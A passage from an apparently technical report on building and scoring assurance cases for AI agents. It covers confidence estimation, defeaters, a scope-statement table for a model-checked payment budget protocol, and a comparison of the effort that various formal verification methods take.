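0.99 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 80%.

Another method adds up the doubts, 1 + 10 + 5 + 5 = 21%, which leaves confidence of at least 79%. This lower bound doesn't require independence, because the chance that at least one claim is false can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. Barrett and colleagues, however, describe both methods as assuming independence. If the doubts overlap completely, confidence could be as high as 90%, the figure for the weakest claim.

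This is confidence in the argument, not a failure rate. It doesn't mean that the controller will overspend in 20% of runs.

The argument for using such numbers is that they help people decide where to do more work and when to stop. Here, becoming certain of the protocol claim would raise the overall figure only from 80% to 81%, while raising confidence in the code from 90% to 99% would bring it to 88%.

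The argument against both methods is that nobody can justify the inputs. Barrett and colleagues tried them on part of an argument about cyberattacks, which claimed that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. For this part to reach 95% confidence, each of its seven components needed about 99.3%, and the complete argument was much larger. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach such figures for claims about future attacks, and report that Bloomfield and Rushby also think reliable absolute values are often unattainable.

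Developers can measure confidence in an argument without probabilities by counting defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure that gives the number of defeaters resolved out of the total, such as 9 out of 10. But a designer can improve this score by listing trivial defeaters and resolving them, and the one left unresolved may be serious, for example that the agent has the company's card. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) says that confidence should depend on how severe the defeaters are as well as how many the developers have dealt with.

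In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimate that scoring an argument with about 350 parts would take 13 hours with their own method, Certus, and 14 and 26 hours with two others. They calculated these times rather than measuring them. About 11 of the 13 hours are for judging 132 pieces of evidence, at an assumed five minutes each. Five minutes may be enough to confirm that a document has approval, but not to check a proof.

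People who have tried to put numbers on these arguments mostly value the exercise more than the result. Two of the DeepMind reviewers used a formal method to weigh the evidence and found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs "were not directly useful". Barrett and colleagues found reliable numbers hard to produce, but thought that trying could improve the argument. For the budget controller, rough probabilities are a reasonable way to decide which doubt to investigate next, but an operator would learn more from the four doubts in the table than from an overall figure of 80%.

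### A scope statement

Most readers will see only a sentence or two about the evidence, so those sentences need to state the limits along with the result. Zhu and Wang list each claim beside its proof, its tests and what it leaves out, and write that "the exclusions are part of the claim". *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, by Zhao, proposes a machine-readable format with fields for the property, a description, the measure, its value, the evidence and the context. The evidence field includes a digital fingerprint of the exact file tested, so a result for one version can't be mistaken for a result about the next. A safety invariant also needs separate fields for assumptions and exclusions, which the format lacks.

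This statement covers the model check of the safe budget protocol, and a designer can copy it and change the entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | At most 2 payments land. |
| System version | Formal model of the safe budget protocol, version 1.0, with the file's fingerprint. Repeat the check if the protocol or the payment service's rules change. |
| Scope | One controller, a budget of 2 and three payment requests. Every order of events and every length of run. |
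| Faults included | Requests that arrive late, out of order or never. Timeouts at any moment before a request lands. |
| Assumptions | Each request lands at most once. The controller reserves a unit and sends the request in one step. Money leaves only through the controller. |
| Method | Exhaustive search with the model checker TLC. |
| Result | The search finished with 19 reachable states and no violation. The same check found violations in the refund, no-check and no-reservation mutants. |
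| Exclusions | The running code, duplicate requests, controller crashes, replies lost after a payment, several controllers sharing a budget, payments by other routes, and whether each payment was a good idea. |

For the written proof, the scope would change to any budget and any number of requests, but the assumptions and nearly all the exclusions would stay the same. For a simulation of 1,000 independent random runs, the scope would have to include how often requests timed out and how many of those requests landed late. The result would be "no violations, so the failure rate under these conditions is probably below 0.3%". If a rule depends on the AI model's choices, the version entry must also include the model's name.

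### What the methods cost

Few studies report effort, and those that do measure different things. These are the most useful figures from the projects described so far:

| Method | Project | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Amazon's DynamoDB | A couple of weeks to write the formal model |
| Model checking and replay | Restaurant payment system, with Claude models | About a day |
| Proof | Processor memory protocol | Two person-years |
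| Proof | 70 TLA+ properties, with GPT-6.1 Sol | $329 for three attempts at each, with 31 proved |
| Property-based testing and related checks | Amazon's ShardStore | 21 person-months |
| Property-based testing | 100 Python packages, with Claude Opus 4.1 | $5.56 per bug report, before human review |
| Trace validation | Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework | About two engineer-months for one formal model and one engineer-week for the next |
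| Trace validation | MongoDB's database server | Two engineers for ten weeks, then abandoned |
| Modelling, checking and replay | 48 systems, with Specula | Median of 3.69 hours and $57 per system |
| External review of a safety case | Gemini 2.5 Pro | About four person-months |

The table's figures can't be used to rank the methods because they cover different kinds of work. The ShardStore team built checks that other engineers went on using for years, while the $329 paid only for proof attempts that started from descriptions and properties other people had already written. The sources give no comparable figures for simulation or mutation testing, and Zhu and Wang give none for their study.

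AI models have greatly reduced the effort of writing formal models and proofs. They have helped less with deciding what the invariant should be and whether the assumptions are true, so that work now takes up a larger share of the total effort. The external review took four person-months and produced no new test of the model.

Evidence can be easy to produce and still leave an important assumption untested. An AI model could probably translate the budget protocol into a second modelling language in minutes, but the new version would still assume that each request takes effect at most once. Sending duplicate requests to the payment service's test system would check that assumption directly.
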